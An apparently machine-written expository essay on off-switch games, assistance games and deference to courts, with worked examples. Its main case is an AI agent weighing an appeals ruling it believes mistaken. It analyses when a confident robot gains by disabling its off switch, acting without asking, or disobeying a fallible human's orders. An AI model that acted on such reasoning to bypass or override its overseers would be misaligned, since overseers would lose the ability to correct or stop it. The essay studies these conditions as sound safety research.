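# Deference as Evidence: Off-Switch Games, Assistance Games and the Authority of Courts

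## The question and the terms it needs

Deference means following someone else's decision when one might have decided differently. AI safety researchers study it with small mathematical models in which an AI system lets a human stop or correct it. In the off-switch game, a robot chooses whether to act, switch itself off or let a human decide. In an assistance game, an AI maximises a human's utility (a number measuring how good an outcome is for that person) without knowing what that utility is, and learns about it from what the human does. The AI in these models defers because the human's choice is evidence about what is valuable. Some legal philosophers give a similar reason for following the law. They hold that lawmakers and judges may know better than a citizen what the citizen ought to do regardless of the law, and that the law deserves attention only as a guide to that.

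Evidence-only deference means following another's decision solely because it is evidence about what is best or correct. Evidence matters less to an agent that is already sure, so an agent that defers only for this reason may have less reason to defer as its confidence grows, and perhaps eventually none. This is fading deference, and in a capable AI system it could mean that human control lapses just when the system is most powerful. It is less obvious whether the evidential view of law has the same consequence for courts.

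### The recordings case

An AI agent manages a company's customer records and must decide whether to keep recordings of customer calls for two years or delete them. In a case against a different company, an appeals court has ruled that the governing statute forbids keeping such recordings. The agent has analyzed the statute and the court's opinion and concluded that the court misread the statute. Keeping the recordings is worth +1 if lawful and −5 if unlawful. Deleting them is worth 0 either way.

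The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the loss from breaking the law should be larger than the gain from the recordings. "Lawful" means actually permitted by the statute, regardless of how a court might later rule or whether anyone sues. The figures exclude fines, legal fees and the odds of detection, though a real compliance department would count them.

That stipulation supposes that a court can be wrong about a statute, and American courts do talk this way. In 1989 the US Supreme Court read a civil rights statute of 1866 more narrowly than several appeals courts had. In a footnote to *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994), the Court denied that the 1989 decision had changed the law. It wrote that a court construing a statute explains "what the statute has meant continuously since the date when it became law", and that the appeals courts had misinterpreted it. So by the legal system's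 own account, an appeals court's reading can stand for years and still be mistaken. The footnote concerns a higher court correcting lower ones, and does not authorise a private company or its software to correct them.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a startup founder who hands market research, product design and investor forecasts to AI agents working without human oversight, and presents the case as more than a hypothetical. One agent scrapes websites, perhaps breaching their terms of service, and another mines patent databases, perhaps infringing someone's intellectual property. Kolt argues that such agents become subjects of law in practice, whatever their formal legal status, because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it.

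A growing body of work also examines how to build the compliance into AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for systems that follow the legal rules that would apply to a human in the same position. It lists choices a designer faces, including which jurisdiction's law counts, which areas of law to cover and which method of interpretation the system should use. The method of interpretation matters for the recordings because a system that can apply one can reach its own reading, which will sooner or later differ from a court's.

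### Confidence, expected value and calibration

Confidence here is a probability: a number from 0 to 1 that the agent attaches to a claim, with 1 for certainty that the claim is true. Write $p$ for the agent's probability that keeping the recordings is lawful. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by its probability. For keeping the recordings it is

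$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-5) = 6p - 5.$$

Deleting has an expected value of 0, so keeping is better only when $p$ exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. The expected value of keeping is +0.4 when $p$ is 0.9 and −0.8 when $p$ is 0.7. An agent can therefore think the court is probably wrong and still do best to delete, because it is not sure enough to risk the −5.

This reasoning assumes that the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it faces 100 questions like this one, puts 0.9 on "lawful" each time, and keeps the recordings each time. If keeping is in fact lawful in 90 of them, the agent gains 90 and loses 50, a net gain of 40. If keeping is lawful in only 80, it gains 80 and loses 100, a net loss of 20. Ten percentage points of overconfidence turn the gain into a loss, even though the agent's calculation for each decision is the same in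 both cases.

An agent can also be perfectly calibrated while knowing almost nothing about any particular case. It could answer 0.6 to every question in a field where the answer is "lawful" 60% of the time. A good overall record can also hide a poor one in disputed cases. In the earlier example of 100 questions and 90 correct answers, suppose that courts have ruled against the agent's reading in 20 cases. The agent could be right in 78 of the 80 undisputed cases and only 12 of the 20 disputed ones. Its overall record would match its stated 0.9, but its rate in the disputed cases would be 0.6, at which keeping the recordings loses 1.4 on average. Deference to courts makes a difference only in the disputed cases, so a company would want to know the agent's record there before relying on its confidence.

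### What the agent might do with the ruling

The agent could weigh the ruling as evidence, which would change its probability that keeping is lawful but not its payoffs. Suppose that probability starts at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that the agent believes the court decides four in five such questions correctly, whether the true answer is "lawful" or "forbidden", and that the court's mistakes are independent of its own. A ruling of "forbidden" is then four times as likely if the statute forbids keeping than if it permits it, so the odds fall to 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 0.826. This is just under the 5/6 threshold, so the agent deletes, even though it still thinks the court is probably mistaken.

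Or the agent could treat the ruling as a reason in itself, so that acting against it lowers the payoff even when the court is wrong. If the reduction is 0.5, the value of keeping the recordings drops to $6p - 5.5$, and the agent needs a confidence above about 0.92 to keep them. If the reduction exceeds 1, no amount of confidence is enough, since keeping them brings at most +1 before the reduction. The ruling is still one consideration among several, and a strong enough opposing one could outweigh it.

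The remaining possibility is that the ruling replaces the agent's own judgment. The agent deletes because the court has ruled, whether its estimate of $p$ is 0.83 or 0.999. It may still believe that the court erred, and may tell the company so, but it does not act on that belief. Legal philosophers call this pre-emption, meaning that a directive replaces one's own weighing of the reasons rather than being added as one more reason to weigh.

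In many cases, an outside observer would see a deleted file whichever approach the agent took. The approaches lead to different behavior when the agent is very confident, which is also when it is hardest for anyone else to check whether that confidence is deserved.

These approaches correspond to different kinds of authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, last revised in 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority's judgment is a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis is, and the belief can be about what one ought to do. A practical authority issues directives that are reasons to act.

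Hurd's *Challenging Authority* (1991) illustrates the difference with an umbrella. When someone who knows the weather advises you to take one, the advice is evidence that you will get wet without it. Your reason to take the umbrella is the rain, and you had that reason before anyone spoke. A mother who orders her son to take his umbrella means to give him a new reason, "because I told you to," and to stop him from acting on his own reasons for leaving it at home. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent, because it comes from who gave the directive and would have supported a different directive just as well.

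Hurd places the request between advice and command. A friend who asks for help gives you a new reason to help, which you then weigh against your other reasons. She calls the power to give such reasons "influential authority" and keeps "practical authority" for commands that also exclude competing reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "practical authority" more loosely. Some of the theorists it covers think a legitimate directive is an especially strong reason that other reasons can still outweigh, while others think it excludes and replaces competing reasons. It is simplest to use "practical authority" for any directive that itself gives a reason to act, and "pre-emption" when the directive also displaces the agent's judgment. An agent that weighs a court's ruling only as evidence treats the court as just a theoretical authority, which is the only kind of authority Hurd thinks law could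 have.

### Rulings and orders

So far the court has decided a case against somebody else and published its reasons, but it has not directed the agent's company to do anything. In this report, a ruling is the court's published statement of what the law requires, and it applies to everyone the statute covers. An order is the court's direction to the parties in a case, such as to pay a sum or delete files. If the court had ordered the agent's principal (the company it acts for) to delete its recordings, hardly anyone would think the agent should keep them because it found the court's reasoning weak. The order would name the company rather than the agent because, as Kolt and colleagues observe, AI systems do not currently qualify as legal actors with duties of their own.

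American lawyers have long argued about how much this distinction matters. Hartnett, in *A Matter of Judgment, Not a Matter of Opinion* (1999), sees a "profound distinction" between a court's judgment and the opinion that explains it, and believes the judicial role is to decide cases, not to pronounce the law. Merrill (1993), in *Judicial Opinions as Binding Law and as Explanations for Judgments*, reports that most people accept that the executive branch must enforce valid final judgments. Whether it must also follow an opinion's legal reasoning when dealing with people who were not parties was controversial, and remained so. More recently, Executive Functions' *The Clear Winner in Trump v. CASA* reports that the Trump administration's lawyer took pains to assure the Supreme Court that the administration would comply with the Court's opinions as well as its judgments, and treats this as a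 historic concession.

That case also shows how narrowly court orders usually apply. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), an interim decision, the Supreme Court held that federal courts likely lack the power to bar the government from enforcing a policy against anyone, including people outside the suit. The Court relied on a long tradition of remedies that protect only the plaintiffs. The injunctions at issue were unusual because they protected so many outsiders, but even they bound only the parties.

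A company still can't safely ignore a ruling in another company's case. Trammell, in *Precedent and Preclusion* (2017), describes a man who sued for government documents about a vintage aircraft and lost. A friend of his, using the same lawyer, then asked for the same documents. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to bind the friend to the result of a lawsuit he had not taken part in, and he went on to win. If both men had sued in the same federal circuit, however, precedent could have stopped the second suit, because an appeals court's reading of the law binds the courts below it even when the litigants are new. Preclusion, the doctrine that binds people to the outcome of a lawsuit, generally applies only to those who took part, whereas precedent also applies to others but typically only within the same jurisdiction.

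The recordings case is harder if the ruling has this kind of force, so suppose the appeals court sits above the trial courts that would hear any suit against the agent's company. Nobody has ordered the company to delete anything, but if someone sued, a trial judge would have to apply the reading that the agent rejects.

### The questions, in order

Does deference really fade in the models? In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that a robot gains by leaving its off switch working, because the human's choice is evidence about what the human wants. They also found that this gain shrinks as the robot's uncertainty falls. In effect, they assume the robot is calibrated, since its starting beliefs match the true odds. We need to work out how far the result holds when the robot's model of the world is wrong or the human makes mistakes.

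Does an evidential account of law imply the same for courts? The parallel with the off-switch game is suggestive but could easily mislead. The human in that game decides based on what is good for her, which she is naturally better placed to know than the agent. A court has no such advantage in interpreting a statute, which the agent can also read. But a ruling may be evidence of more than the statute's meaning, and an agent confident about the text may be much less confident about the rest.

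If deference to courts does fade on this account, would an AI agent that behaved this way be acceptable? A theory of law could correctly explain why rulings matter and still be a poor basis for designing a machine, particularly one whose confidence nobody can readily check. The alternatives also have drawbacks. For example, an agent that lets every ruling replace its own judgment will delete the recordings even when the court is plainly wrong and the company was entitled to keep them.

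## The off-switch game: when deferring beats acting

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built the off-switch game around a robot whose only goal is to do what is good for one human. The robot has a single action in mind, whose utility to her is $U$. She knows $U$ but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over the values $U$ might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

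- It can act at once, in a way the human cannot stop. The payoff is $U$.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of $U$, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, stress that the game models any situation in which an agent could leave a decision to a human. Acting at once can mean disabling an off switch or going ahead without asking. The robot's payoff equals the human's, so it has no interest of its own in staying on. It resists shutdown only when it expects that resisting will be better for the human.

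The robot's incentive to defer, written $\Delta$, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human approves an action of utility $U$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for an average over the robot's beliefs. Then

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the robot leaves its off switch working. If $\Delta$ is negative, the robot acts when $\mathbb{E}[U]$ is above zero and switches itself off when it is below zero.

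Deferring can beat both acting and switching off only if the human's choice depends on $U$. Suppose she approved at random, with probability $q$ regardless of $U$. Deferring would then be worth $q\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which lies between 0, the value of switching off, and $\mathbb{E}[U]$, the value of acting, so it could never exceed both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch of this kind to a lightning strike.

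### A human who never errs

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a perfectly rational human, who approves the action when $U$ is zero or more and switches the robot off when $U$ is negative. To see what follows, split the robot's expectations into good and bad outcomes:

$$P = \Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0], \qquad N = \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0].$$

$P$ is the expected gain from the good outcomes and $N$ the expected loss from the bad ones, written as a positive number. A robot that acts at once takes both, so acting is worth $P-N$. Switching off is worth 0. A robot that defers keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones, because the human stops it in exactly those cases, so deferring is worth $P$. Therefore

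$$\Delta = P - \max\{P-N,\,0\} = \min\{P,\,N\}.$$

Neither $P$ nor $N$ can be negative, so $\Delta$ can't be either. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both $P$ and $N$ are positive and deferring is strictly best. The proof does not depend on the shape of the robot's belief distribution.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) illustrates the theorem with an example that Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, published in 2019. An AI assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, the midpoint. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the hotel, in which case it is worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she turns it down. Asking is therefore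 worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In the notation above, $P$ is 18, $N$ is 8, and the incentive to defer is 8.

Rob would ask even if booking the hotel looked bad on average. With a range of −60 to 40, booking is worth −10 and doing nothing is worth 0, but asking is worth 8, because Alice might want the room.

Now suppose Rob knows Alice better and puts the value between −5 and 25. The midpoint is still 10, so booking outright is still worth 10, but asking is now worth only about 10.4. Alice's veto adds little because Rob can expect to lose very little by booking a hotel she dislikes. If Rob narrowed the range until it contained only positive values, his incentive to ask would be zero, and he would be indifferent between asking and booking.

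### Deferring as a way of learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reasoning behind Theorem 1 as exactly analogous to a standard result in decision theory, that the expected value of free information is never negative. Neth sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent must pick one option $f$ from a fixed set, and can first learn which of several possible facts $E$ is true. Then

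$$\sum_E \Pr(E)\,\max_f\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\geq\; \max_f\,\mathbb{E}[f].$$

The left side is the value of learning $E$ before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. After learning $E$, the agent can still pick whatever it would have picked without it, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do better when at least one possible answer would change its choice.

In the hotel case, Alice's answer reveals whether $U$ is positive or negative. If Rob could learn this and then decide, it would book when $U$ was positive and do nothing when it was negative, for an expected value of $P$. Deferring to an infallible Alice has the same value because she makes the choice Rob would have made if it knew what she knows.

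Good's theorem itself requires that the information be free, that the agent maximise expected utility, and that the agent be certain it will update by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Neth doubts that real AI agents will meet these conditions. An agent designed to give extra weight to worst cases may refuse free information because it could be misleading. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should give some probability to getting its updates wrong. Any such probability makes it rational to refuse information in some possible situation. This is enough to defeat Neth's target, a proof that AI agents always defer, but it leaves open how often an agent would face such a situation.

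### A human who sometimes errs

People's answers are less dependable than Theorem 1 assumes. As Neth points out, Rob might mishear Alice, and Alice might lie, deceive herself or misstate her preferences for strategic reasons. So let Alice give the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. She now approves only a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the good bookings and lets through a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the bad ones, which makes deferring worth $(1-\varepsilon)P - \varepsilon N$. Assume that $P$ is larger than $N$, so that Rob's best alternative is to book. Deferring beats booking when

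$$(1-\varepsilon)P - \varepsilon N > P - N, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{N}{P+N}.$$

For the range of −40 to 60, the threshold is 8/26, or about 31%, so Rob should ask Alice even if she gets almost a third of such questions wrong. For −5 to 25, the threshold is about 3.8%. Neth works through a third case, from −10 to 90, and finds that Rob stops deferring once Alice's error rate passes about 1.2%, which agrees with the formula.

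| Rob's belief about $U$ | Booking at once | Asking an infallible Alice | Asking an Alice who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 | 9.3 | 3.8% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 1.2% |

When the possible gain and the possible loss are the same size, the threshold is Rob's own probability of being wrong. A robot that is 90% sure should then defer to anyone who errs less than 10% of the time. If the possible loss is 20 times the possible gain, even a robot that is 99% sure should defer to a human who errs up to about 17% of the time. A nearly certain robot can therefore still have good reason to defer, provided it recognises how much it would lose by being wrong.

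The threshold is also the point at which a refusal would stop changing Rob's mind. With the range of −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure before asking that Alice would like the hotel. If the error rate is 2% and she says no, this falls to about 16%. But a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, and Rob would want to book anyway.

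Neth uses this case to show that deferring to someone can be worth less than learning their answer. Learning Alice's answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth 40, the same as booking outright. Deferring is worth slightly less, because it commits Rob to accepting a refusal that Rob would rather override. Good's theorem still holds, because Rob expects to lose nothing by hearing what Alice thinks. But the theorem doesn't give Rob a reason to do as she says, and an off switch is of little use unless the robot shuts down when someone presses it.

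Programming Rob to treat Alice as infallible might avoid the problem, but Neth considers this unpromising. An assistant with a false picture of human psychology would do badly at tasks that depend on understanding people, such as negotiation games, and developers would be unlikely to trust it with important work.

Wängberg and colleagues allow for two kinds of mistake, which need not be equally common. If the human wrongly blocks a fraction $\varepsilon_b$ of good actions and wrongly approves a fraction $\varepsilon_a$ of bad ones, their result implies that deferring beats acting when

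$$(1-\varepsilon_a)\,N > \varepsilon_b\,P.$$

The left side is the harm she prevents and the right side is the benefit she blocks. In the −5 to 25 case, blocking every bad hotel would save Rob about 0.42. If she also blocked one good hotel in twenty, Rob would lose about 0.52, so she would not be worth asking. If she never blocked a good hotel, she would be worth asking even if she missed nine bad ones in ten. A robot that is confident in its plan can therefore lose far more from a wrongful refusal than from a wrongful approval, which gives it the most reason to bypass a cautious overseer who stops anything doubtful.

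### Theorem 2

These formulas assume that the human is as likely to err when the stakes are large as when they are small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider a "noisily rational" human, who mostly errs when little is at stake. Her probability of approving is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

She approves an action worth zero half the time, and the probability of approval rises towards 1 as $U$ increases. The parameter $\beta$ measures how erratic she is. As $\beta$ approaches zero, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows without limit, her probability of approving any given action approaches one half.

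Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, by stopping an action the robot expected to be good or approving one it expected to be bad. The action's expected gain or loss has size $|\mu|$. If the human's corrections had nothing to do with $U$, the robot would expect to lose $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ from being overruled.

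The other term is the benefit of deferring, which can offset that loss. $\dot\pi$ is the slope of the human's approval curve, or how fast her probability of approving rises as the action gets better for her. Its average is a rough measure of how well her choices track her interests. The theorem multiplies this average by the variance, because a responsive human is more useful to a more uncertain robot. If the average slope is zero or negative, the robot never gains by deferring, however uncertain it is.

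The proof uses a standard identity for a Gaussian variable, $\mathbb{E}[U\pi(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi]$. When $\mu$ is positive, the robot's alternative to deferring is to act, which is worth $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu$ from the identity leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi] - \mu(1-\mathbb{E}[\pi])$, where $1-\mathbb{E}[\pi]$ is the probability that the human stops the robot. When $\mu$ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so the identity already has the form of the theorem.

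The formula holds for any smooth approval curve, including some that are easier to calculate with than the noisily rational one. Suppose the human estimates $U$ with a Gaussian error whose standard deviation is 10, and approves whenever her estimate is positive. Let the robot expect the action to be worth 10. If the standard deviation of the robot's belief is 30, the two terms are about 10.8 and 3.8, and $\Delta$ is about +7.0, so the robot has a strong reason to ask her. If the standard deviation is 5, the terms are about 0.6 and 1.9, and $\Delta$ is about −1.3, so it has a reason not to ask. The change is due entirely to the robot's greater confidence, since the distribution of the human's error is the same in both cases.

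### What certainty does

Now let the robot be certain that the action is worth some particular amount $u$. There is nothing left to average over, and the definition of $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta = \pi(u)\,u - \max\{u,\,0\} = \begin{cases} -u\,(1-\pi(u)) & \text{if } u > 0,\\[2pt] -|u|\,\pi(u) & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the robot is certain whether its action is good. If the action is good, the only change deferring can make is that the human wrongly stops it. If it is bad, the only change is that she wrongly approves it. The incentive to defer is therefore negative if she has any chance of choosing wrongly, and zero if she has none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues correctly state the corollary that a robot certain of its action's value finds deferring optimal only if the human is rational. However, their printed formula for the incentive appears to attach its two expressions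 to the wrong cases. As printed, it would never be negative, which contradicts the corollary.

If the human is infallible, the robot's incentive to defer shrinks towards zero as its confidence grows, but never becomes negative, so the robot never has a reason to get around her. If she can err, enough confidence makes the incentive negative, and the robot has a reason to disable the switch because it expects to do better by acting before she can stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot a signal about her preferences. In that model, the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

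Infallibility is a demanding condition here, because the human has to know the utility of the action itself and not just her own tastes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a human who reasons perfectly but lacks some of the AI's information. In their main example, she wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has obtained a piece of code that suits one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs from running the code:

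| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The expected payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, which could crash her machine. This is the best the pair can do without further communication, so the AI sometimes acts without asking even though the human never makes a mistake in reasoning.

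Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can sometimes make the AI defer less, so keeping the overseer better informed, the most natural remedy, is not reliable.

Asking must also carry no penalty. Suppose an infallible Alice has to interrupt a meeting to answer, which lowers the payoff by 1. Asking is still worth 17 in the −40 to 60 case, compared with 10 for booking. In the −5 to 25 case, asking is worth only 9.4, less than the 10 from booking, so Rob books. Like a small error rate, a small penalty can lead a confident robot to act without asking, because it gains so little by asking.

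The human is also the robot's only source of information in the basic game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a hindrance to an agent whatever its goals, lists the absence of other sources as a condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. In the one-shot game, another source can't improve on an infallible human whom the robot can consult without losing anything, because deferring to her already secures every good outcome and avoids every bad one. Another source weakens the case for deferring when she is fallible and the source is better.

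### The toddler and the overconfident robot

Resisting being switched off isn't always a fault in a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive safely to school. Its driving might be faulty, but the child could hardly work out what was wrong or respond sensibly. In the terms of Theorem 2, $\sigma$ is low and $\beta$ is high, so $\Delta$ is negative and the car should keep driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the argument concerns the child's limited reasoning and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

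Most people would agree with the car because they share its beliefs about the toddler and the route. But the same calculation would lead a robot to ignore a competent engineer if it wrongly believed that she was confused, or if it was wrongly certain of its own plan. The robot computes $\Delta$ from its own beliefs, whether or not they are reasonable.

The paper's second main remark is that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In the hotel example, suppose the evidence supports a range of −40 to 60 for the value of booking, but Rob is convinced that the range is −5 to 25, and Alice errs 10% of the time. Rob calculates that booking is worth 10 and asking 9.3, so it books. Asking was actually worth 15.4, so Rob gives up 5.4 on average while believing that it has gained 0.7. If Alice had been infallible and consulting her had been free,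 the same overconfident Rob would still have asked her and obtained the full 18.

Underconfidence loses less than overconfidence in this example. If the evidence supports a range of −5 to 25 but Rob believes −40 to 60, it asks when it should have booked and loses only about 0.7. When the human is reliable and the robot has a single action to propose, making robots very unsure of themselves can seem like the right design.

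Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a simulation to argue against making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In the simulation, a designer builds a robot for customers whose preferences vary, and the robot receives a noisy reading of what each customer wants. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Increasing its uncertainty beyond that point strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that distrusts all its evidence can still ask permission but can't tell which action is worth asking about.

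The designer therefore needs the robot's uncertainty to be about right. Neth observes that the off-switch game appealed to people because it is so difficult to write down a correct statement of what humans want. A robot that deferred whenever it was uncertain would not need such a statement. But once the human can err, whether the robot defers depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, and a correct prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

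Neth accepts that refusing to defer can be reasonable when the prior is reasonable, as with the car and the toddler. He worries about a strange prior combined with high stakes, and borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The threshold $N/(P+N)$ rises with the stakes, which should make a robot more willing to ask before doing something irreversible. But $N$ is the loss the robot expects, not the loss people would suffer. A robot that has not considered that people might mind an orange sky will calculate a small $N$ and go ahead without asking.

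## Assistance games: how learning and error change deference

The off-switch game takes the robot's beliefs about the human as given. A working AI system would have to form those beliefs from what people say and do, and they would change as it learned. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more general model that includes this learning, now better known as the assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and the following parts:

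- a set of world states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions
- a set of actions for each player
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants
- a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know
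- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The reward parameter $\theta$ is drawn at random at the start, and only the human sees it. In each round, both players see the state, choose an action, observe each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot pursues the human's reward without copying her desires. For example, after watching her make coffee every morning, it would try to make sure she has coffee, whereas a robot that adopted her reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself.

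The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. From that, a robot that started with no idea about $\theta$ would conclude only that it was above 0.5, guess about 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she instead made one paperclip and one staple, her own items would be worth 0.04 less, but the robot would take her to be indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

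Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the players lose nothing if the robot's behavior depends only on the current state and its belief about $\theta$. This is an exact form of evidence-only deference, because what the human said earlier matters only through the belief it produced. If two histories leave the robot with the same belief in the same state, the same action is best in both, even if the human said "stop" in one and nothing in the other.

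### Obedience falls as the robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies this to a robot that takes orders. In each round, a human orders an action, and the robot can carry it out or do something else. The human knows her own preferences but sometimes gives an order that doesn't fit them. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that estimates her preferences from all her orders so far and takes whichever action looks best. It defines obedience as the probability that the robot carries out the order, and the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward the second robot gets compared with the first.

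Suppose Rob, the AI assistant from the hotel example, now books Alice's flights. Alice either always wants a window seat or always wants an aisle seat, and Rob starts out thinking these equally likely. She asks for the wrong seat one time in five. Rob obeys her first request, which has an 80% chance of being right. It can obey the second too, because if the two requests conflict, they cancel out and Rob has no reason to prefer either seat. If the first two requests agree and the third differs, which happens 16% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 that the third is the mistake, so Rob ignores it. Rob's third booking is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a robot that always obeys. After many requests, Rob knows which seat Alice likes and almost always books it, so it obeys only the 80% of requests that ask for that seat.

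The general results follow the same pattern. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot, which acts on its average estimate of the human's preferences, never does worse on average than an obedient one. The optimal robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. If its estimate converges on the truth, the share of orders it obeys settles at the share that are actually best, and its autonomy advantage over the obedient robot rises to the maximum possible. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features the human might care about, obedience fell over time and the advantage grew. When the human was more erratic, the robot learned more slowly but eventually gained more from disobeying.

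The robot remains as willing to listen as before. Alice's hundredth request is as informative as her first, but Rob now weighs it against the other ninety-nine. In this model, Rob also hears the order before choosing, so it can use the information without committing to obey. Neth draws the same distinction between learning someone's answer and deferring to it.

### When the robot's model leaves something out

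So far the robot has had the right model of what the human might want. Suppose instead that Alice likes the window on short flights and the aisle on long ones, but Rob's model ignores the length of the flight. Three flights in ten are long. Alice still asks for the wrong seat one time in five, so 62% of her requests are for the window. Rob becomes practically certain that she always wants the window, and always books it. It is right on every short flight and wrong on every long one, so it is right 70% of the time. If it had obeyed her, it would have been right 80% of the time.

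The opposite error does much less damage. If Alice doesn't care how long a flight is but Rob thinks she might, Rob has to learn about long flights separately. It obeys her for longer than it needs to, but ends up just as accurate.

Milli and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the number of features in the robot's model. A robot whose model lacked features obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative. A robot whose model had extra features obeyed more than it would have with the true model, but it eventually reached the maximum advantage. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

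A missing feature can also make a robot reject an order the first time it hears it. Suppose a delivery robot rates three routes −1, 0 and 1 for speed, and speed is all it considers. If the human likes speed, the fastest route is best, and if she dislikes it, the slowest is. The middle route can at most tie with the others, when speed doesn't matter to her at all. If she orders the middle route because it is quiet, none of the preferences in the robot's model gives her a reason to choose it over the others, so the robot has no reason to take it. (Milli and colleagues give a version with two features that rise together.)

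Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it estimates preferences. Suppose Rob starts out 90% sure that Alice likes the window, and her first request is for the aisle. If Rob thinks she errs 20% of the time, the odds in favor of the window fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, and Rob still books the window. If it thinks she errs 5% of the time, the odds become 9 to 19, and it books the aisle. So a wrong estimate of her reliability can decide whether Rob obeys. A robot could instead ignore its starting probabilities and adopt whichever preference makes her requests most likely, a method called maximum likelihood. It would book the aisle in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove that no robot of this general kind is more obedient to a first order than one using maximum likelihood. They also prove that a maximum likelihood robot behaves the same however error-prone it believes the human to be, whereas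 the formally optimal robot's behavior can change with that belief.

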